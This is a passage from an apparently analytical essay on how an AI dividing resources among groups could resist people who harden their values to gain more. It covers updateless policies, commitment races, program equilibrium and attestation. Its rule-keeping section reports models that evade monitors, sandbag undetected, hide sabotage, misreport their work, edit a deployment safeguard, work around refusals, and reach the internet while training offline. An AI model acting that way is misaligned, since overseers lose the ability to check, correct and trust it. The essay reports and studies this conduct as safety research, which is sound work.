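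The AI could make this comparison separately for each kind of demand. If 4% of groups sincerely held some demanding religious conviction and only 0.5% would adopt it for gain, the AI would concede to it while still refusing plain demands for more land. But groups seeking an advantage would then switch to that conviction, so the AI has to include them in its estimate of imitators.

These figures count only A's units, but the AI is supposed to serve B as well. Conceding when only B has hardened moves units from A to B without wasting any. Suppose either group may harden, with the same percentages as before. If the AI concedes, units go to waste only when both groups have hardened, and each group expects 42 units. If the AI refuses, each expects 45.1. Refusing is still better, but only if it keeps the hardened share below about 8%, whereas the limit was 32% when only A's units counted. An impartial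 AI therefore needs much stronger evidence that refusing deters hardening than a delegate acting for A would.

### How this differs from a veil of ignorance

Someone choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance lacks certain facts, whereas an updateless AI has those facts but chooses the response it would have chosen without them.

This makes locking the rules less important. An ordinary AI bargaining under rules that human designers chose behind a veil might read B's values, notice that conceding would now be better for everyone, and look for a way around the rules. An updateless AI has no such motive, because its own method of choosing leads it to refuse even when it knows B's floor.

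Having the AI choose the policy also covers cases that nobody foresaw. A comment on Dai's essay suggested the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI would imagine that its creator had time to fill in a table with the best response to every possible input, and would return the entry for the input it received. Designers behind a veil can write only a few rows by hand.

But people can respond to a policy only if they can predict it. Someone who hardened in 2015 on a hunch that a future AI would be lenient would have done the same if the AI had later turned out to be strict. In the AI's calculation, such people belong to the share that hardens whatever its policy. The AI gains nothing by refusing them concessions unless others expect it to treat early and late adopters alike. Updateless reasoning therefore does little about values that people adopted before the AI's policy became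 predictable, so the cut-off date is still useful for those values.

Updatelessness also does not make an AI impartial. The people in Harsanyi's and Rawls's thought experiments choose fairly because they might turn out to be anyone. An updateless AI that cared only about A would choose, before learning anyone's values, the policy it expected to be best for A, and that policy might be to threaten B. The designers still need to decide how much each person's values count. They could use the weights that someone behind a veil of ignorance would choose, and an updateless AI could then keep to them.

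### Which starting beliefs to use

The percentages in the example are assumptions, and an updateless AI would have to take them from its prior, the probabilities it holds before it reads anyone's values. Suppose the prior gives probability *q* to refusal cutting the hardened share to 5%, and 1 − *q* to 40% hardening regardless. If the AI refuses, A expects 47.5*q* + 30(1 − *q*), compared with 34 if it concedes, so refusing is better if *q* is above about 0.23. The AI would therefore refuse everyone with a floor if its prior set *q* at 0.3, but concede to them if it set *q* at 0.2.

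If the AI refuses and then finds that 40% of groups have hardened anyway, it still refuses, even though refusal did not deter them, and A averages 30 units instead of 34. The designers could avoid this loss by adding an exception under which the AI concedes if more than a third of groups turn out to have floors. But leaders would then know that the AI concedes when enough groups have floors, and movements would have a reason to harden together.

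Yudkowsky objected to Soto's essay that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the hard part is choosing which actions should depend on which information. More dependence helps an agent respond well in some situations but lets others exploit it in different ones, as with the exception for crowds. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* and the discussion below it present his argument that this choice always depends on the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors may commit to conflicting policies.

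One commenter proposed that an agent update on what it works out by thinking but not on what it observes, so that it is never discouraged from thinking clearly. Soto doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between the two, and expected that some agents would not respect it. A similar line may be easier to draw in a value bargain, because the AI can separate general facts from facts about particular people. It could update on how readily people change their convictions for gain, using evidence from unrelated situations such as tax rules or compensation schemes, but not on which groups now have floors.

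The prior can also reward stubbornness. If the AI starts out believing that nearly all members of some creed are sincere, it will concede to them, so a reputation for zeal becomes valuable. Members who want that reputation for their creed have to earn it before the designers set the prior, probably by treating their own moderates harshly. The designers could remove this incentive by giving every group the same prior probability of sincerity, but they would then be ignoring evidence that some traditions have kept their convictions for centuries despite great hardship.

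### Opponents who commit first

An updateless AI refuses to reward intransigence because groups respond to its policy. A group can exploit this by making sure that it does not respond. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents that choose only by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does, like a driver in Chicken who throws out the steering wheel. Which side counts as first depends on what each had learned about the other when it committed, not on the time at which it committed. Going updateless is like making many commitments at once.

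Two sides that commit without knowing about each other may both end up with the worst outcome. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each decide, after a little thought, to resist and punish bullying. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into a war that neither meant to start.

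A movement that hardens its members commits itself not to bend, and an AI that always refuses to bend makes the same commitment for A. B gets 90 units if the AI bends, A keeps 50 if B bends, and both get nothing if neither does. A leader who thinks the AI's prior puts *q* below 0.23 should therefore harden the movement's members and make the hardening look unavoidable.

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni explains why smarter bargainers would not just wait to see what the other side does. Alice and Bob each submit a program that will bargain for them. If Bob reads Alice's program before writing his own, he can avoid a clash. But Alice can add a clause that demands more from anyone who looked first, because looking suggests a willingness to give in. If Bob instead writes a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands conflict, Alice can add a clause to exploit that too. So Bob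 may prefer to commit without reading Alice's program and accept some risk of conflict.

If both sides reasoned in the same way, each might treat its own choice as determining the other's, and both could then choose to be fair. DiGiovanni thinks we can't count on this, because two agents may share a decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation and what evidence they have. The leader of a religious movement and an AI would differ far more.

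Greater intelligence may not help either. Soto compares the problem to playing Go, where improving makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself, which improves just as fast. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued the opposite, that an agent can resist influence by not simulating its opponent until it has committed. Within days the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw and kept only a narrower claim, that a suitable rule could stop slightly overlapping commitments from escalating into disaster.

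How much this matters for a value bargain depends on who bears the loss from a refusal. If one AI controls all the resources, it can make B bear the whole loss, so it has no reason to concede and B gains nothing by committing first. The race to commit first returns if B can block the project, or if several AIs represent different groups. The April 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Promising to withdraw the demand if the two clash might not help, since each may expect the other to exploit the promise.

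### Revising a policy after learning something new

An AI that commits early may also have overlooked a possibility entirely, rather than given it a low probability. For example, its designers might build it to treat every floor as a response to incentives, without considering that people can inherit one. Macé, Clifton and Kollin call an agent closed-mindedly updateless if it keeps to its plan even after such a possibility occurs to it. An open-mindedly updateless agent instead revises its prior to the one it should have had if it had known of the possibility, then follows the policy that would have been best on that prior.

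In their example, Alice has never thought of crazy drivers, so she plans to drive straight whatever happens. Then a driver comes straight at her, which she believed impossible, and she thinks of crazy drivers for the first time. She redoes her original calculation with that possibility included, and swerves if she should have given it a probability above 1/10. Ordinary updating would instead have her conclude that this driver is probably crazy.

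A sane driver who foresees this will drive straight at her to put the idea into her head. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. One version of open-mindedness always follows the best policy under the revised prior. The other returns to the old policy whenever revising would let someone exploit the agent. Macé and colleagues prefer the first, since the second can make an agent drive into a crash that it now knows is likely.

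For a value bargain, the open-minded version seems better too, because no designer will foresee every reason why people hold uncompromising values. But a movement's leaders could read the design, find a kind of conviction that it does not cover, and raise people who hold it. The AI could guard against this by accepting a new consideration only if it would have come across that consideration without anyone trying to bring it to the AI's attention. It would then have to trace the origins of arguments as well as of values.

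Supporters of open-mindedness have not settled how far it should go. An online reference page also called *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited by Abram Demski in May 2026, describes the aim as letting some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence. It says that plain updateless decision theory works well on well-defined problems that are likely under its prior, but in some senses does not learn.

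### Making a failed bargain less costly

Even with good policies, some bargains will fail, if only because two sincere holdouts want incompatible things. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) studied what they call safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties who would go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war, so neither side has to accept the other's idea of a fair division.

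Some safe Pareto improvements do not change the incentive to be stubborn. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) starts from a game of Chicken in which both players score −9 if both drive straight and 3 if both swerve. If only one drives straight, that player scores 5 and the other scores 1. The second player also has a move she would never choose, which gives the first player 8 and herself 0. The players agree to play a symbolic version on paper first, then carry out moves and payments that depend on the result. By using this move and sharing the 8 points, they can change the scores to −2 each if both drive straight, 4 each if both swerve, and 5 and 3 if only one drives straight.

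Every score *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. This changes all the scores in the same way, so the players face the same choice. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each still drives straight one time in six, but a crash is now much less bad for the players' scores.

This method needs some gain that nobody was using, such as the 8 points. Dividing 100 units leaves no such gain. If A and B may each adopt a floor of 60, three of the four possible outcomes already give out all 100 units, so raising one group's score in those outcomes lowers the other's. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's argument implies that any change that preserves the structure of such a game must leave every outcome as it was. They also consider selling a contract that pays out according to the result, which works in almost any game that is not a pure contest over a fixed total. But the contract needs a buyer from outside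 the game, and a bargain over the whole future has none.

The only outcome left to improve is the one where the two groups' floors clash and both get nothing. Suppose the delegates keep bargaining as if a clash left both with nothing, but the AI gives each group *k* units when a clash happens. This would be a safe improvement if people's values were already fixed, since it makes one outcome better and none worse. But if groups can still harden their values, the change makes hardening less risky. When neither group can see what the other will do, each hardens with probability 30/(50 − *k*), which rises with *k* and reaches 1 at *k* = 20.

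| Units each group gets if their floors clash | Chance that each group hardens | Units each group expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 32 |
| 10 | 75% | 27.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 |

Judged by their original values, groups do worse when a clash leaves them 10 or 20 units than when it leaves them nothing, because they adopt intransigent values more often. When a clash leaves them 50 units, the groups waste nothing, but both have become fanatics who regard 50 units as worthless.

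The level of 20 units has some theoretical support. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study programs that try to renegotiate to something better for both if their demands conflict. They find that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the floors example that is 20 units, the share of a flexible group that meets a hardened one. Renegotiating to that point would leave a hardened group no worse off in a clash than if it had been flexible, so hardening would no longer carry a risk. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume, roughly, that nobody acts differently towards a party because it is willing to renegotiate. Movements that harden because a clash has become less damaging would violate that assumption.

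In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk calls for work on this problem, which it compares to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects parties to take part in a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so does not encourage higher demands, and it suggests two possible tests. The first requires a party to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. The second, stricter test also requires those demands to be the same whatever the party believed about whether the other side would take part.

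Value bargaining needs the stricter test because people adopt values years ahead, based on what they expect. The AI could therefore soften a clash only between floors that people would have held even if they had expected a clash to leave them with nothing. Two sincere holdouts would pass this test, but to recognise them the AI would again have to trace where their values came from. If a tenth of groups are sincere holdouts, two of them will meet in only 1% of bargains, so softening their clashes would add at most half a unit to what each group expects to get. If the AI mistakenly softened every clash to 10 units, each group would lose 4.5 units.

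## Make the AI's commitment believable

Each defence so far, from equal shares to refusing stubborn demands, deters only people who expect the AI to apply it. Movements decide what to preach, and parents decide how to raise a child, years before an AI learns anyone's values. People therefore have to believe the commitment before the AI that will carry it out exists.

The refusal rule, under which the AI agrees to a stubborn demand only some of the time, shows how firm the belief must be. Suppose B is considering a floor of 80 and gives probability *b* to the AI applying the rule. If the AI simply gives in, B gets 90 units and gains 40. If the AI applies the rule, B loses a margin of *m* units. Either way, converting is as bad for B as losing *c* units. Adopting the floor stops paying when 40(1 − *b*) is less than *bm* + *c*, which means

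*b* > (40 − *c*)/(40 + *m*).

| Exponent in the refusal rule | What B loses if the AI applies it | Belief needed if converting is no burden | Belief needed if converting is as bad as losing 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.3 units | 99.3% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 12.7 units | 76% | 61% |

The gentle version wastes little, but it barely punishes a stubborn demand, so it works only on people who are almost certain the AI will apply it. Leaders and parents, who bear little of the burden of converting, are the hardest to convince.

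### Four questions

Someone who doubts that the AI will apply a rule may be asking any of four questions.

1. Can the AI do the computation that the rule requires?
2. Will the AI keep to the rule when breaking it looks better?
3. Can developers or governments rewrite the rule?
4. Can outsiders check?

An AI that miscalculates, breaks its rule or runs a rewritten one may give B the full 90 units. If people are 90% sure that the AI will avoid each of these failures, and the three risks are independent, they are only 73% sure that it will apply the rule. That is not enough even for the harsher version in the table, unless converting is itself a burden. To be 99.3% sure overall, they would have to be about 99.8% sure on each point. Few strangers could become that confident without outside checks, although such checks cannot make an AI competent or make it follow its rule.

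### Published rules and programs that read each other

The easiest way to inform people is to publish the rule, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer thezvi compared a new version with the old one and found that a principle about controlling side effects had moved from "root" level, which users cannot override, to "user" level, which they can. OpenAI listed the change in its changelog, and it may make little practical difference. But publication only let readers see the change, and a parent who has to trust a rule for 20 years needs some assurance that nobody will change it.

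In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a stronger form of openness, in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's text before choosing a move. Suppose one AI represents A and another represents B in the earlier game, where each group may adopt a floor of 60. Each AI submits a program that stays flexible if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise hardens. Two copies of this program give each group 50 units. If B's AI submits anything else, A's program hardens and B gets at most 20, so neither side gains by switching.

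The commitment is believable because the other side reads the same code that runs. But Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including any outcome in the table of floors that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. A pair of programs that gives B 80 units and A 20 is as stable as a pair that splits the units evenly. Reading an AI's code can therefore show that it will follow its rule without showing that the rule is fair.

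Comparing texts is also fragile, since one extra comment in the code would make the programs clash instead of cooperate. Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, lets two such programs find these proofs even if their texts differ. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) instead designed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, they don't simulate each other forever, because each level of simulation stops with probability ε. With ε at 5%, the chain ends after 20 levels on average, and each level then copies the cooperation of the one below it, up to the top.

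An AI's good track record is a poor substitute for reading its program. DiGiovanni points out that the AI's earlier decisions probably involved much lower stakes, and that its beliefs about others will have changed since then. Two sensible observers could make different forecasts from the same record. A one-time bargain over the whole future has no close precedent.

### Proving which software is running

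Most people will never submit a program to a bargain. They need to know that the AI runs the program its developers published. A technique called remote attestation can partly assure them of this. A chip in the server computes a short fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. Outsiders compare it with the fingerprint of the published program. Apple has used this method since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that an iPhone cannot handle itself. The phone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

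An attested server could run the Nash bargaining formula with weights that a reasoner chose behind the veil of ignorance, and anyone could confirm that nobody had altered the formula or the weights. There would still be several ways to exploit the system.

Attestation is weakest against people with physical access to the hardware, and the developer owns the machines. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. Attestation also shows that a program ran but not that anyone acts on its output, so a government could run the published program in public and divide the land by some other method. The fingerprint identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does, which is a minor problem for a hundred lines of arithmetic but a serious one for a neural network.

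### Why trained networks fit these results badly

A program in Tennenholtz's model is a text with a definite meaning, but a language model is a huge table of numbers set by training. Two companies' models will never have identical numbers, and even one more training step changes a model's fingerprint. Bárász's method can't be used yet either, because nobody can prove how a frontier model will act in an open-ended situation. Simulation is still possible because it doesn't require understanding the network.

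Simulation is reliable only if the network behaves the same way in tests as in real use. OpenAI (2026) had its flagship model GPT-6 Astra continue more than 54,000 real coding tasks with simulated tools. In 9.6% of cases, Astra's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Models that suspect a test do not always behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what an evaluator wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so they are useful for comparing models but less useful for estimating how often a model will fail.

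Outsiders would also need more than 400 tests without a single failure to be 95% confident that an AI breaks its rule less than 0.7% of the time, as the gentle refusal rule requires. Each test would have to resemble a bargain over the whole future closely enough for the AI to treat it as one.

Reading the network's reasoning is not a dependable alternative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes hide sabotage. But OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in the reasoning.

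A designer can avoid some of these problems by keeping the rule outside the network. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions AIs that deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. In a value bargain, a short conventional program could hold the weights and apply the formula, while the network only reads people's values. But the network could then distort the result by misreporting those values. If it reported B's adopted floor as sincere, a program that honours sincere floors would give B 90 units instead of 50, and inspectors would find nothing wrong with the program.

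### Tests of models' decision theory

Whether an AI wants to keep a promise depends partly on its decision theory. An AI that follows causal decision theory chooses whatever will cause the best result from now on, so without a binding commitment it will concede to a hardened group whenever conceding does more good than refusing. An AI that follows functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, keeps to the policy that was best to adopt in advance.

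Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) wrote test questions about problems on which decision theories disagree. They found that the models of the time varied widely in their attitudes and more capable ones leaned towards evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose.

A 2026 experiment showed that training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training the language model Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. The model played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other got −1.

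The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each by its average result against the other 15. If eight cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator averages −0.07 and each defector 1.07. Training then makes defection more common, because it reinforces answers that score above the group's average. A group that always cooperated would average 1 and a group that always defected would average 0, but the experimenters compared answers only within a group.

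After 70 training steps on 32 such prompts, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On the 130 attitude questions from the 2024 set, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two switched the other way. The change depended on wording. Before training, Kimi never called cooperating with a twin irrational, and afterwards it did so in 18 of 20 samples. But when asked whether the online forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training.

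The experimenters designed the test to make the effect simple to detect. They think it very unlikely that companies train on dilemmas like this one, and possible that other training would easily override the effect. Their result therefore shows the direction of the pressure but gives little indication of its size in ordinary training. For value bargaining, this means a developer cannot check an AI's decision theory once and assume it will last through later training. Greater intelligence will not necessarily undo the change either. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites work by Cooper and colleagues arguing that attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves.

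For comparison, the experimenters asked two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which theory they preferred. Both chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. These answers are little reassurance about how the models would act, because endorsing the theory in a philosophical discussion is much easier than refusing somebody who is pleading for an exception.

### Negotiating against stubborn or desperate opponents

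Early evidence suggested that language models yield to negotiators who seem desperate. Bianchi and colleagues (2024) built NegotiationArena, in which models trade resources, bargain over a price and play ultimatum games. A model that pretended to be desperate improved its payoff by 20% against a standard GPT-4. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the tactic matters here because a sincere holdout really is desperate, and an ordinary negotiator can gain by sounding like one.

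In 2025, Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then negotiated with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value being negotiated. The same year, Zhu and colleagues studied AI agents that buy and sell on behalf of consumers and shops. Some overspent or accepted unreasonable deals, which suggests that models don't reliably keep to the limits in their instructions when negotiating.

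Evidence from 2026 is less direct. In one OpenAI test, a model doing a browsing task could find a message board with notes urging it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the notes in 52% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures obedience to strangers more than bargaining, though a delegate that gives in to a persuasive note could also give in to a persuasive zealot. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported, on anecdotal evidence, that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material.

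If delegates are language models that argue with one another, people can gain by becoming more emotionally moving as well as more stubborn. Displays of need can't sway a formula that computes the agreement from the delegates' values, though they may sway the network that reads those values. For this reason too, a formula should determine the final division, not a conversation.

### Whether models keep to stated rules

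The most detailed public evidence on how well AI models follow rules is about OpenAI's models. The table compares two of them, tested without their usual safeguards. The last row comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, and the other rows come from OpenAI.

| Share of test runs in which the model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
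|---|---|---|
| tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| worked around a warning, such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| attacked a planted shortcut when given a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better in all four of OpenAI's tests and much worse in the institute's. The institute's result supports OpenAI's warning that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere. In some of the institute's runs, testers told the model that anything not listed was off limits. It sometimes concluded that an action was outside the permitted scope and went ahead anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden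 it. The institute noted that the model's awareness that it was in a simulation may have caused some of this behaviour.

An AI that is supposed to refuse B would face the same temptation, especially if the rule did not mention a case exactly like B's. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed copy of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main copy, so Astra edited the safeguard to permit an exception and then tried to deploy. Attestation could expose an edited rule, but only if the AI could not also edit the checking software.

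OpenAI's next model did not pass its tests. Rai (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its authority without checking back. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had also become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to choose between persistence and restraint. Persistence helps an AI finish a hard calculation, but it is dangerous when the AI meets a rule it is supposed to obey.

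A different OpenAI model, which was supposed to train offline, found a way to reach a public chatbot on 20 September. Monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, and that it released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving the earlier version.

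The new release did not clearly improve on rule-keeping. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but the model more often omitted known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors in some of them. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and therefore takes similar scores as a sign of decline. That inference is reasonable if the tests stayed equally hard, but the scores alone can't prove it.

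None of these tests involved a value bargain, and most of the tasks were low-stakes. But the tests show that a single developer's models can improve on one measure of obedience while failing another. Someone today would have no good reason to be 99% sure that an AI would keep a promise to refuse B.

### Rating the defences

**Fixed weights and equal shares** only require the AI to count the people alive on a past date and divide resources, although comparing farmland with energy takes some judgement. A short conventional program can apply the result, which leaves a neural network little to reinterpret. A government that thinks its country deserves more can demand a different weight, but everyone would see the number change, and outsiders can repeat the count. This rating applies only if equal shares are the no-agreement outcome. If that outcome is instead the world without the AI, someone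 has to predict a history that will never happen, and nobody can check the prediction.

**A cut-off date** is as easy to publish as a head count, but applying it means estimating what billions of people valued years ago. Outsiders can confirm the date but not most of these estimates. The AI may also be tempted to depart from old values when using present ones would leave everybody better off. Political support for the date will weaken as the share of people born after it grows, because they have the least reason to defend it.

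**A filter for values that people adopted because of the scheme** does badly on all four questions. The AI has to work out people's motives and then penalise people it can no longer deter. Developers could narrow what counts as "strategic" without changing the published rule. If the AI wrongly judged a family's sincere values to be strategic, neither the family nor an auditor could prove the mistake.

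The refusal rule needs only a fair share, a demand and a random draw. But outsiders see only one draw per bargain, so if the AI refuses B, they cannot tell whether it agrees to such demands 56% of the time or never. It should therefore publish the odds and use a public lottery, like those governments already hold. A conventional program would carry out the draw, whereas a neural network with discretion might find reasons to concede. The harder problem is that a powerful group that loses the draw may ask its government to arrange another.

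**An updateless policy** is the only defence that gives the AI its own reason to keep to the rule. But finding the best policy takes a huge amount of computation, and the result can depend on starting beliefs hidden in the AI's neural network. Developers could change those beliefs without outsiders noticing, and later training could change them by accident.

| Defence | Can the AI compute it? | Will the AI keep to it? | Will it survive rewriting? | Can outsiders check? | Overall |
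|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights and equal shares | Good | Good, in conventional code | Fair, since changes are easy but visible | Good | Good |
| Cut-off date | Poor for old values, good for the date | Fair | Fair, and weaker each year | Fair | Fair |
| Filter for adopted values | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Refusal rule | Good, once someone has set the fair share | Fair in conventional code, poor if a network decides | Poor when a powerful group loses | Good, with a public lottery | Fair |
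| Updateless policy | Poor | Fair, because it depends on training | Poor | Poor | Poor |

A partial defence that people believe can do better than a complete one that they doubt. In the example where trade raises the total to 120 units, equal shares limit B's gain from any floor to 10 units. If the AI instead relied on the refusal rule, and failure left both groups with nothing, B could hope to gain 60 units whenever the AI broke the rule. The refusal rule would do better than equal shares only if B were more than 83% sure that the AI would apply it.

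### Locking in a rule that may be wrong

Everything that makes a rule believable also makes it harder to correct. Refusal wastes a great deal if it fails to deter people, and nobody can test beforehand whether it will work in a bargain that happens only once. The table extends the earlier example, in which refusal might reduce the share of groups with floors to the 5% who are sincere. It shows the units each group expects, judged by original values, and how likely deterrence must be to work before locking in refusal becomes better than conceding.

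| Groups with floors if the AI concedes | If the AI concedes | If it is locked into refusing and that deters people | If it is locked into refusing and that deters nobody | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42 | 45.1 | 18 | 89% |
| 60% | 32 | 45.1 | 8 | 65% |
| 80% | 18 | 45.1 | 2 | 37% |

When few people would harden, a lock gains 3 units if it works and loses 24 if it doesn't. A lock makes much more sense when hardening would otherwise become the norm, but designers would have to choose before they knew which case they faced.

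Governments have faced the same choice. In 1991 Argentina fixed the peso at one US dollar by law, after years when few people believed its promises to control prices. People believed the law because breaking it would ruin people with debts in dollars. Inflation fell from over 2,000% in 1990 to about 4% in 1994. But when a long recession began in 1998, the government could not devalue without ruining those debtors, and it kept the peg until January 2002. Unemployment passed 20% that year.

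The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar way that a safety rule for AIs could go wrong. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give approval. The surviving AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives opponents something less harmful to threaten. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult humans. It also worries that steps to stop AIs from committing rashly might delay useful commitments too long. Surrogate goals, for example, may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments.

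OpenAI found a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld the model and released a different one, which is an argument for developers keeping the power to correct their AIs. But a developer with the same power over a value bargain could drop the refusal rule as soon as a favoured group disliked its result. An updateless AI might guard against this by ignoring later instructions to concede, but it would then ignore honest corrections too.

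Designers could lock the weights and the cut-off date most firmly, because most proposals to change them would come from people who stood to gain. The method of reading values should stay open to repair, since it will almost certainly contain errors. But repairs can also move units between groups, so the people who approve them should see test cases with the groups' names and customs swapped, and should decide before anyone calculates who would benefit.

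The AI could also hold back part of the resources for people it turns out to have wronged. If it kept 10 of the 100 units in reserve, a group that hardened its values in the hope of a correction could win at most those 10. That would not help a sincere holdout with a floor of 80, who would have 45 units and could reach only 55. A larger reserve would help more of the people the AI had wronged, but it would attract more imitators. It would also leave more land and energy unused while the AI waited, and some of the people the reserve was meant to compensate would die before they received anything.

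## Test a complete design for exploitable stubbornness

A reserve can compensate only some of the people a bargain wrongs, so a reviewer should try to exploit a design before anyone locks it in. The reviewer should also test the defences together, because a rule that works alone can fail when it relies on a figure that another rule produces. The reviewer can follow these steps.

1. List every way in which a change in a group's values could change what the group gets. The list should include the common scale, floors, the no-agreement outcome, weights and timing.
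2. For each route, hold everyone else's values fixed, run the design on many values the group might adopt, and keep whichever wins most. The search should include values that look reasonable as well as fanatical ones.
3. Compute the gain from stubbornness by the group's original values.
4. Let the other side choose its best reply, then let the first side reply to that, until neither wants to change.
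5. Make a fixed share of groups sincere holdouts, whatever the rule, and record what they lose by their own values.
6. Add errors, both in judging where values came from and in reading what people want.
7. Remove or add one defence at a time and repeat the steps.

A design passes if, for any values someone might adopt, the burden of adopting them is at least as great as the gain in bargaining. For leaders and parents, that burden is close to zero.

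### The design under test

Suppose a design gives groups A and B equal weights, leaves each with an equal share if they fail to agree, and applies the refusal rule to any demand for more than a fair share. The groups are dividing 20 units of coastline, 20 of farmland and 60 of energy. Both value energy at 1 per unit. A values coastline at 1.5 and farmland at 0.5, while B values coastline at 0.5 and farmland at 1.5.

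An equal share of 10 units of coastline, 10 of farmland and 30 of energy is worth 50 to each group. If the groups trade coastline for farmland, each share is worth 60, and the total rises from 100 to 120. The AI ignores floors and threats and divides the gains from trade equally, so each group's fair share is 60.

B would get 67.5 units with its earlier floor of 65, but the refusal rule, under which the two sides agree about 57% of the time, removes the gain. A averages about 51.4 units under the rule instead of 60.

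A reviewer who tested only floors might pass the design without noticing that B can gain from a change in its values. Suppose B's members come to value coastline and farmland equally, at 1 per unit. They now gain nothing from swapping land, so A has to give them energy in return, and the Nash solution sets the amount at 5 units. By their original values, B's members end up with 65, without having refused any compromise. The AI calculates fair shares from people's current values, so it counts the energy as part of an even split and agrees every time. B's gain approaches 10 units as its members' liking for coastline approaches A's.

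B can gain even more by recruiting. If it converts a fifth of A's members, its members' equal shares add up to 60 units. It also gets 60% of the 20 units that trade creates, for a total of 72. The refusal rule does not apply, because 72 is the fair share of a group that size.

### When both sides harden

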